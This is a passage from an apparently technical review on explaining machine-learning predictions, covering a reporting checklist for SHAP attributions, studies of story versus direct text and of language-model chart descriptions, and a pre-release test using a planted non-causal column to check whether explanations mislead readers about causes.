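| 6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold | The attributions add up to the gap from the base value, among others |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
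| 8 | Whether attributions change when the model or data are scrambled | Little similarity to attributions from a randomised model |
| 9 | A measure of accuracy or stability | An error of 0.012 in matching the output's response to small random changes |
| 10 | Known problems that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Items 3 and 4 clarify what a chart labelled only "SHAP values" shows. The full list helps another analyst reproduce the numbers, but a study can complete every item and still mislead readers about causes. The salary model could pass items 8 and 9 with the penthouse ranked first, because both only test whether the attributions fit the model.

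Item 10 is meant to cover causal misreading, among other problems, but the credit-risk example mentions only correlated features. A more useful entry would list the high-ranking features that nobody believes to be causes. It would also classify the evidence for each causal claim in the explanation as an experiment, an adjusted estimate (with its adjustment set) or expert opinion. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, so authors are free to extend it. The checklist belongs in the technical record because a customer manager has no use for most of the entries.

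### Stories and text written by language models

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of putting a causal graph into words on 240 Chinese-speaking adults who already understood what it means to control for a variable. Everyone saw the same two graphs, one about private tutoring and test scores, the other about interest rates and inflation. Half read a direct description of the variables and arrows, and the other half read a story with fictional characters that contained the same facts and numbers and was at most 10% longer.

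Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions, two each on common causes, selection by outcome, and what to hold constant when estimating a total effect. One question tested whether they understood that controlling for self-study removes part of tutoring's effect on scores. Story readers answered 91.5% correctly and direct readers 87.9%. In the planned main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high for story readers as for direct readers, but the 95% interval, 0.34 to 7.10, was too wide to tell whether the story had helped. A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across the population, gave an odds ratio of 1.89 (1.02 to 3.48).

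The questions were too easy to separate the groups well, since 77% of participants got all six right. The clearest difference was on the total-effect questions, where the second analysis found an advantage of 9 percentage points for the story (3 to 15), but this was an exploratory comparison based on two questions. Every group received a text, so the experiment does not show how much either version added to the graph.

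In a separate study, Deng and colleagues let 24 people switch freely between graph, direct text and story. All of them used the graph or its numbers to work out the structure. Most used the direct text to check the direction of an effect and the story to understand an unfamiliar process, but seven found the story distracting. This suggests that an explanation people will act on should start with a short direct statement and make the story optional. A story also doesn't protect readers from a wrong graph. The advice about blue and green misled people by turning true correlations into a plausible sequence of events.

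Many teams now ask a language model to write the text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had 128 participants rate seven explanation charts, five of them for tabular data, both with and without a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. In an earlier sample of 63 people, descriptions by GPT-4o raised these ratings by a similar 0.43 and 0.30 points.

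Participants answered no questions about what the charts meant, so the higher ratings could reflect better understanding or only more confidence. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that fluent text may create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks. They also instructed the language model to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any known accuracy improvements, which may have encouraged trust directly. For example, the description of a circuit-board heatmap stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase trust without making the chart clearer.

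Of these three studies on helping readers, only Deng and colleagues' measured whether readers reasoned correctly about causes, and it used graphs that the researchers supplied, with no prediction to explain. This gap matters more for model-written text, because language models often present associations as causes when they summarise research. A description that does this with a SHAP chart could score well on both of Truss and colleagues' ratings.

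### A test to run before release

The first part of the test uses a column that the team knows has no effect. Random numbers would be too easy, because a good model mostly ignores them. The planted column has to predict the outcome without influencing it, and there are two simple ways to make one:

- Copy the outcome and flip it in 20% of rows. The new column is then an effect of the outcome.
- Copy a real cause, such as usage, add noise, and delete the original column. The new column then shares a hidden cause with the outcome, as reported bugs do.

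A program made up these values, so changing them cannot affect anyone's decision to renew. The column should have an ordinary name, such as "account reviews", because the person or language model writing the explanation would recognize the test from a name like "test_column". The team trains a copy of the model on the altered table, confirms that shuffling the planted column lowers accuracy, and runs the usual process for producing explanations.

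Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text classifiers, in which researchers plant words as shortcuts and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. When the explanation has two statements, the one about what the model used should include the planted column, because the model does use it, and the one about the outcome should not present that column as a cause. For the column with a hidden common cause, the statement about the outcome may also say "we do not know whether this has an effect", because the remaining data cannot show whether it does.

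One success is weak evidence, so the team should repeat the test with new random values and different customers. Even if no explanation in 20 independent runs presents the column as a cause, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

Next, the team produces explanations for several models that are about equally accurate. This comparison, used earlier to detect unstable attributions, can also reveal where the causal claims come from. The statement about what affects renewal should stay the same across models, because retraining a model does not change why customers renew, although the statement about what the model used may change, because different models can rely on different features. If the statement about renewal changes too, the writer has probably been inferring causes from the attributions.

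The last part needs readers from the intended audience, who should work on invented cases so that nobody acts on a planted feature. One group sees only the prediction and the other also sees the explanation. Both answer two separate questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100, following Tešić and Hahn:

- Do customers with more account reviews renew more often?
- Would you recommend more account reviews as a way to get customers to renew?

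The group without the explanation is necessary because people may already believe that account reviews help. A good explanation can raise answers to the first question but should not raise answers to the second. The questionnaire should also include a feature with a known effect, such as sales calls, because otherwise an explanation that makes readers doubt everything would appear to succeed. A further question about what the chart shows can offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer, as Xuan and colleagues did.

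A team would also need roughly 130 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment (3% of the variation in answers).

Ratings alone may also understate how many readers take the explanation as causal, since readers of research abstracts often described a finding as causal even after reading a note that it was not causal evidence. The team can therefore ask each reader to write one sentence of advice for a colleague, as Charles and Kendall did, and count how many readers recommend changing the planted feature. Someone who does not know which group wrote each sentence should do the counting.

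The team should decide before the test how large a rise in the action ratings it will tolerate. If the rise exceeds that limit, the writer can revise the explanation and test it on new readers. If revisions do not help, it is better to remove the non-causal features from the version for people who will act on it and keep them in the technical record for auditors.
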